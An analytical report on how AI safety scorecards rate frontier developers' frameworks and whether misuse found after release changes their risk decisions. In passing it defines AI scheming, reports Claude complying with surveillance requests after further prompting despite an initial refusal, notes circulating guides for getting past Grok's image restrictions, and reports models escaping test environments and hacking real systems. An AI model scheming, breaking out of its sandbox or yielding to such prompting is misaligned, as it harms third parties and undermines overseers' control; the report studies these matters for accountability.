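Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can improve its internal process while simplifying the public description of it. Google DeepMind's staff may still examine every item on the old list. Companies also have a legal reason to publish less detail, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Deleting a list of evidence from the framework reduces the risk of a fine without changing anyone's work.

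Some edits are hard to explain as simplification. Changing "will" to "may" gives the company more freedom without making the sentence shorter or easier to read. The change means the company no longer wanted to be held to the old promise, though it doesn't prove that the company intends to use the freedom, since lawyers often prefer cautious wording out of habit.

The rewrite makes it harder for outsiders to check Google DeepMind's practice against its framework, even if that practice stays the same. Under version 2.0, a journalist or regulator could ask whether the company had considered attempted misuse when it reviewed a safeguard, and a "no" would have meant it had not followed its framework. Under version 3.0, almost any activity after release could count as post-market monitoring. SaferAI is therefore right to lower its mark for the written commitment. The lower mark is only weak evidence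 about what the staff do, because the rewrite would look the same whether they had stopped the work or expanded it.

A published explanation would help separate the two possibilities. In May 2025, one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic relaxed part of the security standard the model had to meet, and SaferAI marked it down partly because it gave no justification. Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI, earlier versions of its framework had committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 removed this unilateral commitment, but Anthropic published its reasons at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can be more open about such revisions.

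The reasons had little to do with evidence from use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still gives the same explanation, that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may become less safe. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore based the biggest change in the history of its policy on a forecast about its competitors, which outsiders can dispute but cannot check against a record of misuse or failed safeguards.

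### What Anthropic promises now

The new policy provides for more regular use of post-deployment evidence than version 2.2 did. Anthropic says it continually assesses the danger of jailbreaks using methods that include "threat intelligence", red-teaming and bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report weaknesses. It also promises to use its Risk Reports to publish changes to its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

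A Risk Report covers every model that is publicly available on a given date. For each one, Anthropic must describe the safeguards and how effective they are, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also describe notable changes to its safeguards since the previous report and explain how they affect overall risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment and development. They pass their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

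Through this process, a misuse case from an analyst could inform a deployment decision. But the policy does not require Anthropic to include misuse cases in its reports. The reports must contain evaluation results and, "as appropriate", other evidence the company considered. A report could meet this requirement whether it described account bans and new jailbreaks in detail or gave only test results.

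Some of the thresholds now depend on how people use AI as well as on what it can do in tests. One applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough to carry out sabotage. The same model could meet this threshold when it runs code inside an AI company but not when it writes marketing copy, so Anthropic has to know how a model is actually used to apply the threshold. For now, Anthropic expects it to matter mostly inside AI companies, so the relevant evidence will often come from its own staff and systems instead of its customers.

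Anthropic also set a safeguards goal of making its own red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Each jailbreak that an outsider finds first would be evidence that the internal testing is not good enough, and the comparison is concrete enough for Anthropic to report whether it met the goal.

The weakest part is still the search for unfamiliar risks, on which version 2.2 scored 0%. Anthropic must now document how it chooses which threats to assess, and must cover at least those in its table of thresholds. That documentation is useful, but it isn't a process for finding threats missing from the list. SaferAI would probably still give low scores if it applied its two criteria for novel risks to this text.

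SaferAI's decision to read only frameworks may also lead it to misjudge Anthropic, which has moved much of the detail about its safeguards out of its policy and into its Risk Reports. Anthropic promises either to follow the descriptions in those reports or to report notable departures, usually in a later report. A rater who reads only the policy would see less detail and might conclude that Anthropic had weakened its commitments, even where the reports contain more than the old policy did. A rater could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real weakening, because Anthropic can change its reports more easily than its policy, which it can change only with the board's approval.

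Anthropic has also revised the policy itself quickly. Version 2.2 lasted more than nine months, but Anthropic followed version 3.0 with three updates by the end of May 2026, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. The May update revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A rating of a single version can therefore become outdated within weeks, although readers can see what has changed since in Anthropic's change log.

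Timing is also a problem for feedback. Anthropic's Risk Reports can be six months apart, and a report's cut-off date can be 30 days before publication. The policy requires extra analysis between reports in only two situations, both involving models that are more capable or riskier than those already analysed, so a serious misuse case involving an existing model would not trigger it. If Anthropic discovered such a case just after one report's cut-off date, it could wait about seven months before publishing what the case meant for its risk assessment. It could tighten a safeguard on the day of the discovery, but the schedule would not require it to reconsider the threshold or the risk model any sooner.

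## What do AI Lab Watch and other scorecards measure, and why do the rankings differ?

AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for what they had published about their practice as well as for promises in their frameworks, so it covers some of what SaferAI leaves out. Zach Stein-Perlman launched the scorecard in 2024 and ran it alone. In May 2025 he announced that he had replaced it with a new version and redone the content from scratch (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*). He has not maintained it since September 2025, and its scores predate the rewritten Google DeepMind framework and Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause.

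Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies could take to improve safety, collected public information on what they were doing, and grouped the criteria into seven categories. On 13 July 2025 AI Lab Watch had these weights and scores for the six highest-ranked companies:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
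| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% |

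Risk assessment here means testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, including experiments that measure how much it helps people with a dangerous task. Scheming means an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while undermining safety measures to gain power. Some readers of the 2024 version objected that the criteria favoured this kind of worry over others, and scheming still counted for nearly twice as much as misuse in the new version.

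Two AI Lab Watch categories are closely related to the use of post-deployment evidence. Under misuse prevention, companies should prepare to stop catastrophic misuse through the API once their models can enable it. Under information sharing, they should tell others about incidents, risks and capabilities. As Stein-Perlman describes them, neither category covers whether a company revises its risk assessment.

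Even so, the companies rank differently on these two categories alone. Averaged using the categories' relative weights, Anthropic scores 21%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 11%, Google DeepMind 8%, and Meta and Microsoft 0%. These averages are not AI Lab Watch figures. xAI tied with Microsoft overall but moves ahead of Google DeepMind here because most of its small total came from sharing information.

### A scorecard whose author doubted the scores

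Stein-Perlman wrote in his announcement that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mainly as a collection of information. On the site, he added that he endorsed the words more than the numbers because the weights and most of the scores were judgement calls.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site displayed so many numbers if its author felt that way. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute, and that a more cautious presentation would leave out real information. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts of a lot of prose, usually where companies differed most or scored very high or low.

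Another reader reasonably asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered. Stein-Perlman could defend a large gap, such as Anthropic's 35% against Meta's 0% for sharing information, by pointing to documents that one company had published and the other had not. He would have had more trouble defending the difference between OpenAI's 5% and Google DeepMind's 4% for preventing misuse. Stein-Perlman's defence supports using the numbers as an index to the text, a more modest use than ranking companies by their totals.

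### Related items in other assessments

Several other assessments include something about what happens after release, though most of them ask whether a company discloses information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven of these form a new group on post-deployment monitoring:

- a public bug bounty that covers the model
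- a process for outsiders to report flaws
- a policy on legal action against researchers who test the model in good faith
- disclosure of major security incidents
- disclosure of misuse incidents
- coordination of evaluations with government bodies
- a way for users to give feedback, with a summary of what they say

These indicators cover the supply of evidence reasonably well. A company with all seven would have several ways to hear about problems and would tell the public about some of them. But the indicators don't cover what the company then does with a report, and disclosure of misuse incidents counts for only one point in a hundred. IBM, which got the highest total at 95, is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks SaferAI scored.

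The mean total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, and Wan and colleagues found that the use and impact of models after release were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. In their comparison, Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and one of those two was the bug bounty. Anthropic therefore did at least as well as OpenAI on the other six monitoring indicators, including misuse incidents.

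Cooperation with the researchers also affects these scores. The index's official summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that Anthropic did not prepare a report on itself in 2025, so the researchers compiled one. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of that difference may come from the effort a company puts into answering, since staff can find information that outsiders would miss.

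A more recent review by the non-profit Partnership on AI looked only at what companies publish about the effects of their models. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers 13 providers and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rates progress on reporting incidents and usage policy violations as moderate for the leading companies and limited for the rest. Providers report child sexual abuse material, but the public doesn't know how common other forms of misuse are. The report also found that providers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on broader safety concerns. That could bias the evidence a company receives, because someone who notices a new kind of harm may not have an obvious place to report it, unlike someone who finds a software flaw.

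An earlier study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), came closer to addressing who can act on the evidence. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to share information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards. The study checked 16 companies against 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

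All 16 companies had joined a forum for sharing information, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that actually shared information on risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Giving access for testing is useful, but it is different from telling the government about misuse cases.

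Wang and colleagues' most relevant indicator is whether a company identified a trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse of its products, and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Both had made trust and safety assessments part of their pre-launch process and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. These arrangements resemble the step at which an analyst passes a case to someone who can change a decision, and few raters examine that step. OpenAI failed the indicator although it had the highest overall score in the study, 83%.

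A score of zero doesn't prove that OpenAI's team lacked authority, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. They note that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of compliance.

Researchers at UC Berkeley published an assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), they found that the companies aligned to varying degrees with high-priority practices for general-purpose AI, and they called for stronger documentation and controls in several areas, including post-deployment management. They probably took these practices from the university's own *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The finding is consistent with the low marks elsewhere,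 but eWeek's account does not rank the four companies.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI's latest ratings put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while other raters put Google DeepMind or its parent company well ahead of Meta. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose expert panel grades published material and companies' survey answers, did so in both its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). In FLI's grade averages, one point equals one letter grade, and a C is worth 2.

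| Assessment | Date of the scores | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | July 2025 | 20% | 22% |
| AI Lab Watch | July 2025 | 21% | 5% |
| FLI | July 2025 | 1.76 (grade average) | 1.06 (grade average) |
| SaferAI, latest ratings | after September 2025 | 20% | 21% |
| FLI | Summer 2026 | 2.01 (grade average) | 1.32 (grade average) |
| Wang and colleagues | evidence to December 2024 | 76.7% (Google) | 66.7% |

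The transparency index's results are consistent with those of FLI and AI Lab Watch. Six companies, including Google and Meta, appear in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. Among those six, Meta ranked first in 2023 but last in 2025.

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and FLI all published scores in July 2025 and already disagreed then, so different dates can't explain the disagreement. Dates do matter for other comparisons, such as FLI's 2026 edition against AI Lab Watch's 2025 scores. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in that FLI edition, so the two sets of scores describe the company at different times.

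The rankings probably differ mainly because SaferAI scores promises, while the others also score practice. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in July 2025 that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because it made few solid commitments in its policies. AI Lab Watch had a whole category for safety research, in which Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%. The gap was equally large in risk assessment, where they scored 29% and 1%. Those two categories account for more than 11 of the 16 points between the companies' overall scores, while misuse prevention and information sharing together account for 1.5.

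Meta's lead in SaferAI's ratings, on the other hand, depends heavily on one passage. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet that apparently contains SaferAI's marks from July 2025, has a criterion on whether a company states, at least in words, how much risk it will accept. Meta got 90% and Google DeepMind 10%. After weighting, that difference accounts for nearly two points of the total, roughly Meta's entire lead. A clear statement of acceptable risk is useful because thresholds should follow from it, but a company can write one without examining any misuse cases.

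FLI's 2026 grades partly support this explanation. If the rankings differ because some scorecards rate promises and others rate practice, Google DeepMind's lead over Meta should shrink when FLI's reviewers consider only safety frameworks, and it does. Google DeepMind leads by about two-thirds of a letter grade overall, but by a third in the Safety Frameworks domain, where it has a C and Meta has a C-. Since Google DeepMind is still ahead in that domain, something else must account for the rest of the difference between the rankings.

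No choice of category weights could put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in AI Lab Watch, because Google DeepMind scored higher in all seven categories. SaferAI's order depends much more on the weights. In the July 2025 sheets, Meta led on risk analysis by 36% to 31%, but Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) has Google DeepMind ahead on governance by 16% to 15%. Giving more weight to governance and less to stated risk tolerance could easily reverse Meta's two-point overall lead.

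The choice of categories affects the rankings more than the percentage given to each one. SaferAI has no category for contributions to safety research, and AI Lab Watch had none for how clearly a company states its risk tolerance. Both omissions are reasonable for each scorecard's purpose, but each gave one of the two companies an advantage before scoring began.

Reviewers' discretion also adds uncertainty. If a SaferAI rater had given both companies 50% on stated risk tolerance, they would have come out about level. Reviewers can disagree even on yes-or-no questions. In the study of the White House commitments, two team members independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6%, so they initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators for a typical company. Google finished only three indicators ahead of Meta. The team settled each disagreement by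 discussion, which probably improved the scores, but a different team might have settled some of them the other way.

AI Lab Watch had only one scorer, Stein-Perlman. Its 16-point gap between the two companies is too large to be explained by a few borderline marks, but one person's view of what counts as evidence could shift a whole category in the same direction. FLI's panel and Wang and colleagues also put Google ahead, which makes it less likely that the order came from Stein-Perlman's own judgement. However, all three drew on many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker support than three fully separate studies would give.

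### What to read if feedback is the question

These totals are of little use for judging whether a company learns from its deployed models. The item scores are more useful, but they give a mixed answer for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's marks show that Meta has the stronger written promise to revise its framework and risk models. Google had more public evidence in 2024 that its trust and safety staff could influence a launch, and in July 2025 Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information on risks and Meta 0%. These findings are compatible because SaferAI's marks concern promises, while the other findings concern practice.

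An item's name can also mislead. In the governance sheet of July 2025, xAI got 75% for its procedures for escalating incidents, the same as Anthropic, while Meta got 10% and Google DeepMind 0%. xAI's score was based on its draft framework. A month later, xAI weakened the framework's promise about notifying law enforcement. Anyone who copied the 75% into a later comparison without the passage it was based on would have credited xAI with the earlier, stronger promise.

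The written reasons usually contain more information than the marks. For example, Stein-Perlman gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind nearly identical scores on misuse prevention, but his August 2025 post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* assessed their reporting on protections against biological misuse differently. He wrote that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan based on classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), with decent evidence that the safeguards were fairly robust. He did not think the evidence amounted to a complete safety case. Google DeepMind also used classifiers, but its report contained almost no information about its safeguards and did not even mention that they blocked harmful outputs.

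That difference matters a lot for feedback. If a company publishes how robust a safeguard was at release, outsiders can compare a later jailbreak with that claim and ask what the company changed. They can't do this if the company doesn't say which safeguards it uses. The post came six weeks after the July scores, so the 5% and 4% may not reflect everything he discussed in it.

Companies' claims about safety were also changing quickly. Stein-Perlman noted that until about three months before his post, AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their most powerful models might give extremists substantial help with biological weapons. Once a company says this, its case for safety depends on safeguards that must keep working against real users. A rating made before that change may provide little evidence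 of whether they do.

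## Have findings from real use visibly changed companies' risk decisions?

Findings from real use have changed which accounts companies ban and which requests their filters block, and companies have said so publicly. Published cases in which such findings changed a threshold or a release decision are much harder to find. The cases below, from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, are mostly from 2026. For each one, it matters what the company found, what it changed, and whether it publicly said that the finding led to the change. If it didn't, outsiders can only guess at the connection from the timing.

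### Biological research with Claude

The fullest account comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases, four of them dated to May 2026, of scientists who used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

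In two of the cases, Anthropic's classifier worked as intended. It blocked a grant application for research that would make a virus spread more easily. It also limited a bird flu researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that those models gave mainly clerical help.

In the other three cases, the classifier let most or all of the work through. One person used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. Two researchers redesigned toxins and venoms. The classifier was working as designed, since Anthropic had built it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons. These users were experts, and the toxin researchers were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

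This finding concerns who might misuse the AI and for what, so it affects the risk model as well as the safeguard. Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It now thinks that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users, and says that observing these cases helped lead it to that view. Among the cases here, this is the clearest published link between real use and the question of who should have access to a model.

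However, Anthropic presents this as a view about how companies should deploy such models. In its account of the biological cases, it doesn't mention revising a threshold or changing access to a particular model as a result. The changes it reports are account bans and updates to its safeguards, enforcement and threat intelligence. In at least one case the bans had limited effect, because the operator of a platform serving dozens of researchers regained access within days.

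Anthropic attributes Claude Fable 5's much stricter limits on biological questions to test results. Tests had clearly shown that the company's older models could not give meaningful help to a sophisticated user, but tests of its newer models no longer gave a certain answer. The timing could easily lead an outsider to conclude that misuse had prompted the limits, because Anthropic released the model in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the month after it discovered most of these cases.

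### Weapons, surveillance and hacking

Anthropic also reports misuse of Claude to develop software for conventional weapons, a category it had not identified before its previous threat report in November 2025. It describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to work on the weapons themselves, including a guided rocket and a drone swarm. The other two involved procurement and intelligence gathering.

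Anthropic banned the accounts and launched new classifiers to block work on high-yield explosives and weapons. It mentions the classifiers right after writing that it used findings from its investigations to improve its safeguards. Anthropic has therefore publicly linked its findings to changes in its safeguards, although it doesn't say which case led to which change.

Anthropic's researchers also built new tests of how well models can locate people from fragmentary information and engineer weapons, and found that models were steadily improving at both. Anthropic writes only that it developed the tests "in tandem with" the report, so it is an inference that the misuse prompted them. If it did, evidence from real use has changed what Anthropic measures before it releases a model.

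Anthropic admits that its safeguards performed unevenly in the surveillance cases. In one case, Claude refused a request at first but complied after further prompting. In another, it complied over many sessions. It refused to profile people for two groups linked to Iranian security agencies, but it helped with much of the groups' surveillance software. Anthropic writes that it is using findings from these cases in new safeguards and, for some of the cases, in training its models.

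The response can also come too late for the people affected. A consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the design work. But the finished platform runs on local models that Anthropic doesn't control, so the company can use what it learned only to prevent future cases.

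Anthropic's main conclusion about hacking is that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Its report describes individuals and small groups who attacked many victims in campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. This closely resembles the hypothetical ransomware case, in which a developer wrongly assumed that an attack needed a skilled human. A company that makes this assumption in its risk model should revise it in light of the report.

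Anthropic lists three responses to its hacking cases: bans, stronger safeguards, and sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners. The list doesn't show whether anyone also revised an assumption in the cyber risk assessment. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team that investigates misuse, says the team works with the company's safeguards staff to improve defences. Findings can therefore reach the people who maintain the filters, but someone else may be responsible for the risk assessment.

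### What OpenAI reports about misuse

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. Its June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes ten cases, including social engineering, covert influence operations and cyber threats. OpenAI wrote that every operation it disrupts "enables us to refine our defenses". This links findings from real use to changes in its defenses, but only very generally. The sentence doesn't identify a filter that OpenAI changed, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

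In the October edition, OpenAI reported that an influence operation, probably from Russia, had returned after an earlier disruption. It also reported that more of the people it banned seemed to be using several companies' models. Both findings suggest a ban alone may achieve little.

People who misuse AI also tend to combine it with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). This makes the interpretation step hard, because OpenAI may see someone translate a message or polish some code without seeing the operation it belongs to, and must then estimate how much its model contributed to the harm.

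The subjects of the reports also limit how much they could change risk decisions. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams, covert influence operations and one case of what OpenAI calls "virtual targeting". OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not for romance scams. OpenAI could investigate every scam thoroughly and fix every weakness it found without any reason to revise a threshold.

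### xAI and Grok's sexualised images

*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get xAI's chatbot Grok to undress real people in photographs, including children. The Future of Life Institute cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of them depicting children.

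On 4 January xAI warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. These measures are a documented change to a safeguard. There is little doubt that the scandal prompted them, because xAI announced them during it and they address the same misuse.

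The change was also too narrow. Journalists soon found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. If the company had asked how the harm occurred, instead of where people had noticed it, it would probably have restricted both products at once.

In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of the images might date from before January, so they are better evidence of poor moderation than of a failed filter. The guides are more worrying, because xAI could have found them as easily as a journalist.

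The same article reports that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. The company had therefore estimated the risk from the problem, but the estimate covered the danger to shareholders, which a company can reduce without making the product safer.

In July, xAI responded to alleged misuse of Grok by suing a user for the first time. It accused the South Carolina man of generating child sexual abuse material with the chatbot (Stanciuc, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, 2026). Two state attorneys general instead hold Elon Musk's businesses responsible, arguing in lawsuits filed in November that they avoided safeguards when they designed and launched Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026).

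### Anthropic's pause on new releases

The most drastic decision in this group was Anthropic's pause on the general release of new advanced models, which it disclosed in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the pause in an essay, writing that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

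This explanation contains no evidence from use. Anthropic could have reached the same conclusion from laboratory tests, misuse cases or both. The misuse cases may well have contributed, since the company had described the limits of its biological classifier two months earlier. But that is a guess based on timing, and the limits on Fable 5 show how easily such a guess can be wrong.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted that delay, but his statement is not evidence about the separate decision to pause releases. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the danger of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place "and how they test them". This fits a decision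 based on testing, though it doesn't rule out other evidence.

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped their testing environments, which may also have influenced the pause. Johnson notes that some hacked into real systems. Anthropic published an assessment of its own incidents in September. The affected systems belonged to outsiders, but the models were taking tests, not working for customers. If those incidents contributed to the pause, they would show Anthropic learning from its testing.

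### Would the ratings have registered these cases?

The last column of the table gives the rating item that comes closest to each case, though SaferAI's criteria score only promises.

| Case | What the company changed | Published link to real use | Closest rating item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological research with Claude | Accounts, safeguards, and its view of who should have access | Yes | SaferAI 3.2.4.2, feeding novel risks into risk models |
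| Conventional weapons software | Accounts, new classifiers, new tests | Yes for the classifiers, inferred for the tests | SaferAI 3.2.4.1 and 3.2.4.2, finding novel risks and feeding them into risk models |
| Surveillance and hacking with Claude | Accounts, safeguards, model training | Yes, in general terms | SaferAI 3.2.2.1, whether safeguards still work |
| Scams and influence operations with ChatGPT | Accounts, unspecified defences | Yes, in general terms | Foundation Model Transparency Index, disclosure of misuse incidents |
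| Grok's sexualised images | Image editing by the Grok account on X | Yes | FLI, Major Safety Incidents & Response |
| Anthropic's pause on releases | A release decision | No | SaferAI 2.2.4, pausing when a safeguard falls short |

SaferAI's marks match Anthropic's practice least well in the weapons cases. Anthropic noticed a new kind of misuse, built a filter against it and designed tests for it, which is close to what SaferAI's two criteria on novel risks require. Yet SaferAI gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy only 0% and 10% on those criteria. The marks are accurate for the policy, which did not promise such a process, but they would have misled anyone who took them as a description of what Anthropic's staff do.

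Meta scores best on feedback, but it may not have acted on warnings from its own staff. In court filings unsealed in January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general alleged that Mark Zuckerberg had personally approved letting minors use AI companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta called this portrayal inaccurate and selective.

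If the allegation is true, the warnings reached the person with the most authority in the company but did not change the decision. The warnings may have been based on foresight rather than evidence from use. A jury later found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and ordered it to pay $375 million. Meta had tried to keep AI chatbots out of the trial, and the verdict doesn't settle this allegation. SaferAI's scores would not reflect the episode either way, because Meta's framework covers catastrophic risks.

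FLI is the only one of these raters with an indicator for how companies respond to actual harm. It added this indicator, which covers major incidents, in its Summer 2026 edition. The entry for xAI describes the company's January responses and the gap that journalists found afterwards. xAI got an F for current harms, the domain that includes this indicator, and its overall grade fell from D to F.

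It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to Grok's images, because the indicator is one of nine in its domain, alongside safety benchmarks and user privacy, and reviewers grade the whole domain without fixed weights. xAI also did not answer FLI's survey, for the first time since the first edition. FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Wired's findings, Anthropic's September report and the pause on releases.

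FLI also credits OpenAI for publishing regular reports on misuse, whether or not the cases lead OpenAI to revise a risk assessment. FLI acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Most of the table has the same limitation, because the main source for most of these changes is the company that says it made them. The exception is the Grok case, where journalists tested the change themselves.

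### What published cases can prove

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. By comparison, the September report contains a small selection of cases. Anthropic writes that it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they are not typical. Many of the bans were probably routine and offered no lessons about severe risks, so the total doesn't measure how many lessons the company missed.

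A selection like this can prove that a finding led to a new safeguard at least once, but not how often that happens, because the company chooses which cases to publish and has an obvious reason to prefer those it handled well. Anthropic's admission that its safeguards were uneven makes its report more credible, since a company interested only in its reputation would have left that out, but the report covers only misuse that Anthropic detected.

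A company's silence also doesn't prove that it changed nothing. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with more than a million records, including users' conversations. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek never replied to the researchers, but the database was inaccessible about half an hour after they made contact. Because the change was specific and almost immediate, the warning very probably caused it. Timing is good evidence in such cases, although this one involved a data leak and not a failure of a model's safeguards.

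Companies may also have legal reasons to keep quiet. When a father sued Google in 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had driven his son to suicide, a spokesperson defended the company's existing safeguards, saying that Google works with mental health professionals on them and that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline many times. Google may have reviewed the case and strengthened those safeguards afterwards, but a company being sued has little incentive to announce that it found something to fix.

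## How much can public documents reveal about a company's internal process?

Public documents show what a company has promised and what it did in the cases it chose to describe, but they don't show whether misuse cases routinely reach the people who assess risk. A rating based on these documents can therefore be too high or too low.

### Good practice with thin documents, and the reverse

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI can underrate a company that does more than it discloses and overrate one that promises a detailed process but doesn't carry it out. An underrated company's misuse analysts might meet the owner of the cyber risk assessment every week and log every change, while its framework has one vague sentence about monitoring. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI's missing model card for Grok 4 as an example of poor follow-through.

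Outsiders could tell that xAI's model card was missing because companies normally publish one. But if a company breaks a promise to revise its risk models after a new kind of misuse, its public reports may not show it.

SaferAI also scores the presence of a commitment, not its quality. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a company that promises outside audits and then picks auditors without enough expertise or independence. Similarly, a company could truthfully promise that a committee reviews misuse cases every quarter, even if the committee meets for only ten minutes and has no members who understand biology.

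The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses a wider range of evidence but has much the same problem. Companies control what they disclose, so FLI finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to take their official reports on trust. It therefore chose indicators that could show meaningful differences between companies. For example, it left out spending on security for model weights (the files that make up a trained model) because companies rarely disclose it. This makes the grades better supported, but it also makes the Index less likely to cover internal matters such as who reads a misuse case.

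### What a written promise is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader can learn from a framework. Suppose 50 of 100 AI companies have a working loop, meaning that misuse cases reach the risk assessments and can change them. Half of the companies with a loop describe it in their frameworks, and 20% of the companies without one claim to have it.

Thirty-five frameworks describe a loop, 25 of them truthfully and 10 falsely. A company whose framework describes a loop therefore has a 71% chance of having one (25 in 35). Of the 65 companies whose frameworks don't mention a loop, 25 have one, so the chance for these companies is 38%. Before reading the frameworks, the reader would have put the chance at 50% for every company.

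The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often companies with a loop describe one than companies without. Here, 50% of companies with a loop describe one, compared with 20% of companies without, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. For a reader who starts with even odds that a company has a loop, a description raises the odds to 2.5 to 1, a probability of 71%.

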